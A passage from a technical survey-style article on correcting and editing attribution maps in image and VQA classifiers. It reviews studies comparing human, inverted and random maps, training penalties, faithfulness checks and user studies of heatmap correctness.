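| SCR, inverted maps | 75.7% | 49.2% | 59.1% |
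| SCR, changing random maps | 69.6% | 49.2% | 61.5% |
| Penalty without any maps | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

Fixed random maps also did as well as human ones, scoring 48.1% with HINT and 49.1% with SCR. None of the differences between good and bad maps on VQA-CP was statistically significant. Models trained on different maps were right or wrong on the same questions about 90% of the time.

The last row comes from a method that Shrestha and colleagues designed to test their explanation. It trains on the usual loss plus a term that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, including the right one:

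$$L = \text{BCE}(p, y) + \text{BCE}(p, 0)$$

$p$ is the model's list of scores, $y$ is the list of correct ones, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard measure of the distance between them. The extra term applied to only 1% of the training data and contained no information about where to look. It raised accuracy by 8.8 points, about as much as the human maps did.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that all these methods work by making it harder for the model to fit the training data. The model then relies less on which answers were common in training, which helps only if different answers are common in the test. The first and last columns of the table support this. Accuracy fell with every method, both on the training data and on VQAv2, where guessing common answers still helps.

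The human maps did have some effect on attributions, since models trained on them were more likely than the others to rely on a relevant region. But for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region was not one of the three that people considered most relevant.

### Were the maps and tests good enough?

One reply is that the human maps in such experiments were too poor for the models to learn from. The VQA models receive a list of objects from a separate detector instead of the whole photograph, and the training software transfers the person's map to whichever detected objects overlap with it. If someone marks a cow and the detector has misidentified it, the model is trained to rely on the wrong object when it answers "cow".

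In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) counted how often this goes wrong on GQA, a large set of questions that a program generated from detailed descriptions of photographs. Only 30% of the training questions came with all the visual information needed to answer them. On average, the overlap rule marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of them had the right content.

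They therefore repaired the training data by inserting missing objects, correcting wrong ones and marking only objects whose content matched. They also selected the test questions for which the detector had found everything needed. The test questions again had different common answers from the training questions. The table shows each map-based method's accuracy gain, in percentage points, over a model trained on the same objects without maps.

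| Method | Ordinary training, all questions | Ordinary training, answerable questions | Repaired training, all questions | Repaired training, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +1.7 | +3.3 | +6.3 |
| AttAlign | −0.9 | −0.7 | +1.4 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.4 | −1.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| SCR | −0.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.8 |

Three of the four methods lowered accuracy on the full test with ordinary training, but all four raised it with repaired data. VisFIS, which combines several kinds of explanation loss, gained the most. Accuracy also depended on the quality of the map. When Reich and Schultz kept the repaired objects but went back to marking them by overlap, VisFIS's accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 68.8% to 66.4%.

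This is better evidence that a map's content can matter, but the comparison doesn't include inverted or random maps, so some of the gain could still come from the effect that Shrestha and colleagues found. Repairing the objects alone raised accuracy on the answerable questions by 6.6 points, slightly more than the best map-based method added on top of that.

The repaired maps also relied on GQA's question-generating program rather than on human drawings. Because the program generated each question, the objects the question is about are known. Reich and Schultz found no consistent gain when they tried the same approach on a dataset with maps from people, who had sharpened the parts of a blurred picture they needed to see. But those questions were also harder to match to particular objects, so it's unclear whether the human maps were the reason.

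Another argument for maps comes from *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which replaced a trained VQA model's attention map with an ideal one that covered the objects needed for the question. Accuracy rose by 8.00 points with the ideal map and fell by 7.39 points with a random one.

This is consistent with Shrestha and colleagues' finding that random maps did no harm, because the two experiments changed different things. A random attention map at prediction time removes information the model needs. Shrestha and colleagues used random maps in an explanation loss, which is one of several influences on training, and the trained model still computes its own attention for each question. The 8-point gain is roughly the most that prediction-time edits could add if the user always knew which objects matter. It doesn't show that a model can learn to find those objects from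 corrected maps.

The same paper reports mixed results on that point. Without any supervision of its attention, the model answered 51.3% of the questions in GQA's development test correctly. One method that trains on human-like attention lowered this to 50.0%, and another, based on adversarial learning, lowered it to 48.0%. A third, which takes the relevant objects from the text, raised it to 53.0%. Chen and colleagues reached 53.5% by training the model on both the regions and the steps of reasoning that lead to them. Training on the regions alone gave 50.3%. They reached 53.7% by showing the model examples of misleading regions as well as correct ones. These gains are small, but they are less obviously due to the model forgetting common answers, because this test doesn't deliberately change which answers are common.

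The tests may also be at fault. In a second paper from 2024, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz examined the correct answers that a standard model gave on a version of GQA with changed answer frequencies. The model was right on 44.6% of the questions, but about two thirds of those correct answers did not properly depend on the relevant objects. A method could therefore teach a model to look in the right place but barely raise its score on such a test, or raise the score a lot without teaching it to do so.

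Their alternative is to keep the question and edit the list of objects. If the question is "What animal is on the sofa?" and the answer is "cat", they change the cat to a dog or a bird, and the model has to change its answer. The same type of model got 40.1% of the original questions right and 16.3% of the altered ones. After training on repaired objects, without any maps, it scored 41.7% and 64.4%. Its ordinary accuracy hardly changed, but it became much better at using the relevant object. Part of that improvement may come from the similarity between the altered test pictures and the repaired training pictures, since the relevant object always has the right content in both.

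### When the map and the accuracy come apart

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021) examined the connection from the other side. If a model generalises badly because it looks in the wrong place, then methods that improve its accuracy on new data should also improve its map. They checked this on three tasks with a built-in shortcut:

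- In small artificial pictures, the model had to tell one cross from two. A box in one of the bottom corners gave away the answer in training, and its position was reversed in the test.
- In chest X-rays from two sources, the model had to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one source. In the test, 90% came from the other. The mask of relevant areas was a circle that left out the edges of the picture.
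- In another set of X-rays, the model had to detect pneumonia. The shortcut was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front, again with a 90% link that was reversed in the test. The masks were boxes that marked the areas with signs of pneumonia.

The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues and a variant called GradMask discourage sensitivity to pixels outside the mask. ActDiff gives the network each picture twice, once intact and once with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises differences between the two internal representations. The simplest method trains only on the shuffled versions.

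Viviano and colleagues trained each model ten times. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model gives a sick patient a higher score than a healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. They measured the map by its overlap with the mask, as intersection over union. These are the results for the X-rays with a reversed shortcut, using gradient maps:

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
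|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Better maps went with better accuracy in the artificial pictures, but not in the X-rays. For the heart, the most accurate model had a slightly worse map than the ordinary model. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, although its map overlapped with the boxes a little less than before. GradMask had the best map but was no better than guessing. The results were similar for maps made with two other methods, integrated gradients and occlusion.

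So masks can help a model resist a shortcut, but the model's map is a poor guide to whether they have. This is probably because many shortcuts, unlike the box in the artificial pictures, have no particular location. If one hospital's machine produces slightly brighter images, every pixel is brighter, including those over the heart. A model can then use only the pixels over the heart and still identify the hospital.

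Training with the masks could also hurt performance when the X-rays contained no shortcut. In that case, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 for the heart and 0.76 for pneumonia. ActDiff reduced these to 0.63 and 0.60, while GradMask left them almost unchanged, at 0.94 and 0.75. Correcting maps as a precaution, without knowing whether the model uses a shortcut, could therefore make the model much worse or do little harm, depending on the method.

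Even the gains depended on knowing about the shortcut in advance, because Viviano and colleagues chose each method's settings using validation data in which the shortcut was already reversed. A hospital that hadn't noticed the shortcut would have no such data. The researchers also point out that their datasets were small and the shifts between training and test data were large, so the link between maps and accuracy may be stronger elsewhere.

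### Controls for a claimed gain

Comparing a corrected model only with the original one leaves many explanations open. Each of the following comparisons removes one of them:

| Compare the corrected model with | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A model with the same extra training and data but no maps | The model only needed more training |
| Models trained on inverted maps | Any disturbance of the attributions would have helped |
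| Models trained on random maps with the same area marked | The content of the maps didn't matter |
| A model with a simple penalty that uses no maps | The gain came from fitting the training data less closely |
| A model trained on automatic maps that nobody edited | The software did the work, not the user |
| A model trained on extra labels that took equally long to collect | The user's time would have been better spent on labelling |

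Most of DeepFuse's gain in accuracy came from ordinary fine-tuning, which is why the first comparison is necessary. The gain from the maps is the difference between the corrected model and the best of the controls. On VQA-CP, HINT scores 8.1 points above the original model but 0.7 points below the model trained with the penalty without maps.

Random maps might discourage a shortcut by accident when it has a fixed location. If each random map marks a fifth of the picture as irrelevant, it will mark a star in the corner in about a fifth of the pictures. Ross and colleagues found that correct marks on 5% of the images could be enough to change the rule a network learned. Random maps also mark useful areas, which should weaken the effect. Inverted maps can't discourage the shortcut this way because they never mark the star as irrelevant.

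The test data matter as much as the controls. Nobody should use them for feedback while editing, or the result will resemble the rising development scores in the film review experiment. One test set should keep the shortcut as it was in training, to measure any accuracy lost through the correction under familiar conditions. In a second set, the shortcut should be unrelated to the answer, not reversed as it was in the DeepFuse and X-ray tests. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy on the training data, because a steep fall there suggests that the model has lost some of what it had learned instead of learning to use the right parts of the input.

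Comparisons between correcting maps and labelling more data should account for the time each takes. Raghavan and colleagues' participants could judge five words in the time it took to label one document, so judging a word was worthwhile if it helped the model at least a fifth as much as a label. Redrawing a map usually takes longer than choosing a label, so a corrected map has to improve the model more than a label does. DeepFuse's participants spent an average of 25 minutes on their corrections. At an assumed five seconds per photograph, each could have labelled 300 new photographs in that time.

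## Is an edited map still a faithful explanation?

A model can answer well on held-out data and still have a misleading map, so faithfulness needs its own test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness by two conditions. The first, *agreement*, requires the attributions to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input. The second, *validity*, requires the changes to be of a kind the model was trained on, because its response to unfamiliar inputs may be a poor guide to how it handles normal ones.

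### Display edits

After a display edit, the map no longer matches the model's behavior. With the background erased, the cardinal map implies that removing the background from the image would leave the score at 6, but the score would fall to 3. The map now shows what the birdwatcher thinks should matter. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also distinguishes what a model does from what a person would do with the same input.

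The opinion may be worth keeping, for instance as the first draft of a training edit, but the system should store it next to the model's own map rather than in place of it.

A map can also come to reflect people's opinions without anyone erasing anything, if a system adjusts its maps until people like them. In *Interactive Personalization of Classifiers for Explainability using Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Chandramouli, Zhu and Oulasvirta (2023) had 12 students and staff at their university tune a classifier of cat and dog breeds by rating its maps. Participants rated each map from 1 to 10 on how much of the animal's body it covered, how much of the main features it covered, and how well it avoided the background. An algorithm then used the average rating and the classifier's accuracy to choose new values for three settings. Two controlled how the classifier trained, and the third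 controlled how much the software blurred a photograph before dividing it into segments. Each participant spent about seven hours on the study, including 20 rounds with each of two sets of photographs.

Ratings typically rose by around 2 points, while accuracy fell by up to 2% from about 97%. On new photographs, participants also preferred the maps made with their own settings to a baseline, without knowing which was which.

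All three marks measure plausibility, and the procedure included no measure of faithfulness. Suppose the classifier recognised Chihuahuas partly by the sofas they sat on. A faithful map would colour the sofa and get a low mark. The algorithm might then find training settings that make the classifier rely on the dog, which would be a real improvement. Or it might find a blur setting that merges the sofa with the dog, which would change only the map. The marks can't show which of these happened.

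A second comparison shows that changing the picture alone can affect how people rate an explanation. Chandramouli and colleagues gave everyone the same classifier and changed only the blur setting. For breeds they had seen during tuning, participants still rated the personalised setting higher than the software's default. Their ratings don't show whether the new segments were more or less faithful.

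### Prediction-time edits

A prediction-time edit starts a new computation. If the system masks the toy classifier's background to 0, the edited map correctly describes the new score of 3, but not the original score of 6.

Even the new answer needs a map of its own, because the region a user selects only limits what the model can use. In the invented example for CHM-Corr++, four body patches and the beak give the cardinal a lead over the tanager of

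$$4\,(0.78 - 0.80) + (0.90 - 0.50) = -0.08 + 0.40 = 0.32$$

The screen marks all five patches as selected, but the whole lead comes from the beak, and the body patches slightly reduce it. The selection also doesn't show the effect of the shortlist.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, built masking into the classifier itself. One network draws a mask $M$ for each image $x$, and the system computes

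$$x_{\text{masked}} = M \odot x + (1-M)\odot N$$

where $N$ is random noise with the same mean and spread as the image, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A second network learns to classify both the masked and the intact image. Another term in the training objective pulls its internal representations of the two together. Where the mask is 0, the second network receives only noise, so its answer to the masked image can't use those pixels directly. Formby and colleagues describe the remaining region as causally sufficient for the prediction.

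That is a strong guarantee about the masked image but a weaker one about the intact image. If the toy classifier's threshold were 2.5, it would output "cardinal" with or without the background, but half of the intact photograph's score would come from the background. Even similar internal representations of the two images don't prove that the model used the same evidence for both.

The mask can also carry information from the parts it hides, because whoever draws it has seen the whole picture. For example, a network could learn to draw masks of different shapes for different classes, and a user who has already recognised the bird can keep selecting patches until the model gives the same answer.

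Panigrahi and colleagues warn that users may edit until the explanation fits their beliefs, a kind of confirmation bias, but they did not test this. Such a user can be misled even if every map is faithful. Suppose that one edited photograph in ten produces a map with the beak as the most important part. Someone who expects the beak to matter most and tries ten independent edits has a 65% chance of finding at least one such map ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). That map may be faithful for its own edited photograph, but the user would be wrong to treat it as typical and ignore the other nine. An interface could make this mistake harder by keeping every attempt in view and asking users what they expect before each edit.

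### Training edits

After a training edit, the user's drawing shows what the retrained model should rely on, while a map computed from that model shows what it does rely on, as far as the attribution method can tell. If the two match, training has made the map look right, but the model's reliance on the erased feature may have changed much less than the map did.

A one-feature model shows how this can happen. Let its output be

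$$f(b) = \sigma(10b - 5), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $b$ is the strength of the background feature. The gradient is $10\,f(b)\,(1-f(b))$. At $b = 1$, the output is 0.993 and the gradient is only 0.066, so a gradient map would show the background as nearly irrelevant. But removing the background, by setting $b$ to 0, drops the output to 0.007. The model depends on it almost completely.

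Now add a penalty on the squared gradient. At $b = 1$ the penalty is 0.0044, so there is very little for training to reduce. There is also a bad way to reduce it:

| Model | Output with background | Output without background | Gradient at $b=1$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma(10b-5)$ | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.066 | 0.0044 |
| $\sigma(20b-10)$ | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 | 0.0000008 |

The second model has a penalty more than 5,000 times smaller and a map that looks almost perfectly corrected, but it relies on the background slightly more than the first model does.

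The result depends on which gradient the system penalises. The measure that Ross and colleagues used here equals $10\,(1-2f(b))$, or about −9.9 at $b = 1$, so it would detect this case. But it is zero at $b = 0.5$, where the output changes fastest. Any gradient describes the model at only one point, while the user wants the model to ignore the background everywhere.

Ross and colleagues' formula also penalises large weights, which would discourage the second model in the table. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) show in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that gradient penalties depend heavily on this kind of smoothing. They trained a small network on points with two coordinates and penalised its sensitivity to the vertical one. Without smoothing, the gradient in that direction was about zero at every training point, yet the boundary between the classes still curved with height.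 Strong smoothing straightened the boundary, but it can also stop a model from learning the features it needs.

Their alternative is to change the marked pixels during training and require the right answer anyway. One version, IBP-Ex, calculates bounds on the model's output over a whole range of values for those pixels and trains on the worst case. Heo and colleagues tested it on three tasks with a shortcut:

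- Pictures of digits, each beside a coloured patch that gave away the answer in training and pointed to a wrong answer in the test.
- Plant leaves to sort into healthy and diseased, with an uninformative background in the test.
- Skin lesions, where a coloured patch appeared in about half of the harmless cases.

These are the accuracies on the group of test images that each model handled worst:

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
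|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| Both | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

On the digits, the gradient penalty and IBP-Ex did about equally well, but their gradients were very different. Over the coloured patch, the typical gradient was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with IBP-Ex, nearly 3,000 times larger. Relative to the rest of the picture, though, it was larger with the gradient penalty, at 0.26 compared with 0.05 for IBP-Ex. Either model could therefore seem to have the cleaner map, depending on whether the software rescales the colours for each picture.

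*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to the largest gradient found when the marked pixels vary around their actual values. In the one-feature model, searching as far as $b = 0.9$ raises the largest gradient only from 0.066 to 0.18, but searching as far as $b = 0.5$ raises it to 2.5. The search range therefore has to be fairly wide. On skin lesions, the method's best version reached 78.2% on the worst group, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary gradient penalty and 51.7% for no penalty. Training edits can reduce reliance on a shortcut, but a low gradient in the marked area is poor evidence that they have done so.

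Ghitu and colleagues also cite research showing that gradient maps can change drastically while a model's predictions stay nearly the same. A map can also show little sensitivity in the marked areas because the model has become insensitive to marked and unmarked areas alike. On the skin lesions, they found that the ordinary gradient penalty had this effect, and the model's average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%.

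Information about a shortcut can also remain in features the user never marked. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied penalties on the weights of a model's final layer. If a shortcut and a genuine feature always occur together, a penalty that favours using few features may keep the shortcut and drop the genuine feature. Other penalties shrink both. These methods use no drawings, but the same problem applies to edited maps. If the toy classifier's "body" detector also responds to leaves, the background still has some influence through that detector after the user sets the background's weight to 0.

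### How wrong can a map be before people notice?

An edit may misplace a highlight slightly. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether slight errors do harm, using 200 people who had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw a wavy line with a heatmap over it and predicted whether an AI would label it A or B. The line was a random walk of 200 steps with a small peak (A) or valley (B) added somewhere along 30 of them. The random ups and downs were about as large as the added feature, so people needed the heatmap to know where to look.

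Each participant saw heatmaps with one of four levels of correctness, which the researchers set by sliding the highlight sideways. At 70%, for example, the highlight was off by nine steps and covered 70% of the true region. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | AI's labels predicted correctly | Named the right pattern afterwards |
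|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People did significantly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because most people were already close to guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so the study doesn't show whether a small error is safe.

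The averages hide a split between participants. A faithful map made understanding possible for some of them but didn't guarantee it. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the labels, while many others did little better than chance. When the heatmaps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 75% of the labels. Only 12 of the 23 high scorers could name the right pattern.

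When the heatmaps were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%. Their ratings were related to their actual performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct. So a user who has moved a highlight to the wrong place may not feel confused by the result.

The study used no real model, and nobody edited anything. The simulated AI was also always right, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was correct about the task too. An edited map is often correct about only one of them. After a display edit, the highlight may cover the region a good model should use, while the actual model uses a different one. Baer and colleagues suggest that future studies vary the correctness of the AI and of the explanation independently.

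### Recomputing the map

The simplest check after a training edit is to make a new map with a method that training did not penalise. For the one-feature model, integrated gradients from $b = 0$ to $b = 1$ give the background an attribution of 0.987, which equals the change in the model's output when the background is removed. Comparing this with the gradient of 0.066 would reveal the problem.

Choosing a method that works differently helps, since two methods can agree and both be wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP and two gradient-based methods on 116 features inside a language model, by changing each feature and measuring the effect. With a linear classifier, all three methods got the same scores. Their attributions had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects but −0.05 with the direction, so the methods' agreement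 didn't show whether raising a feature pushed the answer up or down. These were internal features, so the figures may not carry over to maps of images.

When attribution methods disagree, someone has to decide which one to believe. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared methods on tabular data and found that none was best in every setting. One way to choose is to test the methods on models whose workings are already known. *XAI-Units* (Lee and Wong, 2025) supplies such models. Each is built to show one behaviour, such as two features that interact or cancel out, so the right attributions are known in advance. Passing these tests is a reason to consider a method, though a large network may combine many such behaviours at once.

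### Removing or swapping the marked parts

A more direct check is to remove parts of the input and measure how far the model's score drops. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when the marked parts are removed, and *sufficiency* is the drop when only the marked parts are kept. If the map is faithful, the first drop should be large and the second small.

The way of removing a part can decide the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. They removed patches in order of importance and recorded the model's confidence along the way. A lower score means that confidence fell faster, so the map had found patches that mattered:

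| How they removed patches | Random order | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Blocked from the model's attention | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

When Poolpol and colleagues masked patches in black, a random map scored about as well as a real one, but when they blocked the patches from the transformer's attention, all three methods in the table clearly beat random order. They attribute the difference to the unfamiliar inputs that masking with a fixed value creates, which is a failure of validity. They also found that most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in cancerous scans, even though the methods' scores differed a lot. The study covers one model, which was right on only 57% of the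 test scans.

A user can also pass both removal tests by marking too much. A drawing that covers the whole picture is perfectly sufficient, and removing it leaves nothing to support the answer. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) gives a less extreme example, comparing a tight mask with one that includes features the model clearly didn't use. On a standard pair of measures, the tight mask scored 0.981 and the larger one 0.986 when pixels were restored, and both scored 0.118 when pixels were deleted. After subtracting a penalty for mask size, the tight mask scored 0.617 and the larger one −0.019.

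A similar problem arises with text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that common measures can be unfair when they remove different amounts of information for different maps. A system that compares a user's map with the model's original should therefore remove the same amount for each.

Removal also can't separate features that occupy the same place. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives background texture and an overall colour tint as examples that are hard to tell apart in a heatmap. Deleting the background removes both. Swapping is more precise here because the user can change the tint and keep the texture, or replace the leaves with a different real background. However, the new background may have its own effect.

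### Making the shortcut and the true feature disagree

If cardinals always appear among the same leaves, a model that uses the bird and a model that uses the leaves will give the same answers. Telling them apart requires testing them on cardinals elsewhere and on other birds among those leaves. Heo and colleagues ran this kind of test with digits, where each coloured patch pointed to a wrong digit. Such a test directly measures which feature determines the model's answer, without requiring anyone to interpret a map.

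Real data may not contain the necessary cases. For the skin lesions, Heo and colleagues report accuracy for three groups:

| Training | Harmless, no patch | Harmless, with patch | Cancerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |

After the correction, the model classified harmless lesions without a patch more accurately but recognised fewer cancers. The most informative group would be cancerous lesions with a patch, but none of the three groups contains them. A researcher could paste patches onto photographs of cancers, but the images might be unnatural enough to affect the model's predictions. The high accuracy for harmless lesions with a patch is also hard to interpret. Heo and colleagues note that those photographs were consistently taken at a different scale, which may have made them easier to classify even for a model that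 didn't use the patch.

The test also covers only shortcuts someone has already thought of, and a map may not show the others. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model learned to recognise sheep by a red patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures. It then labelled a sheep as a cow, presumably because that picture had no patch. A Grad-CAM map of the picture could not have marked the missing patch. The researchers found the cause by tracing the answer back to the training pictures that had influenced it most, where the influence was concentrated on the patch.
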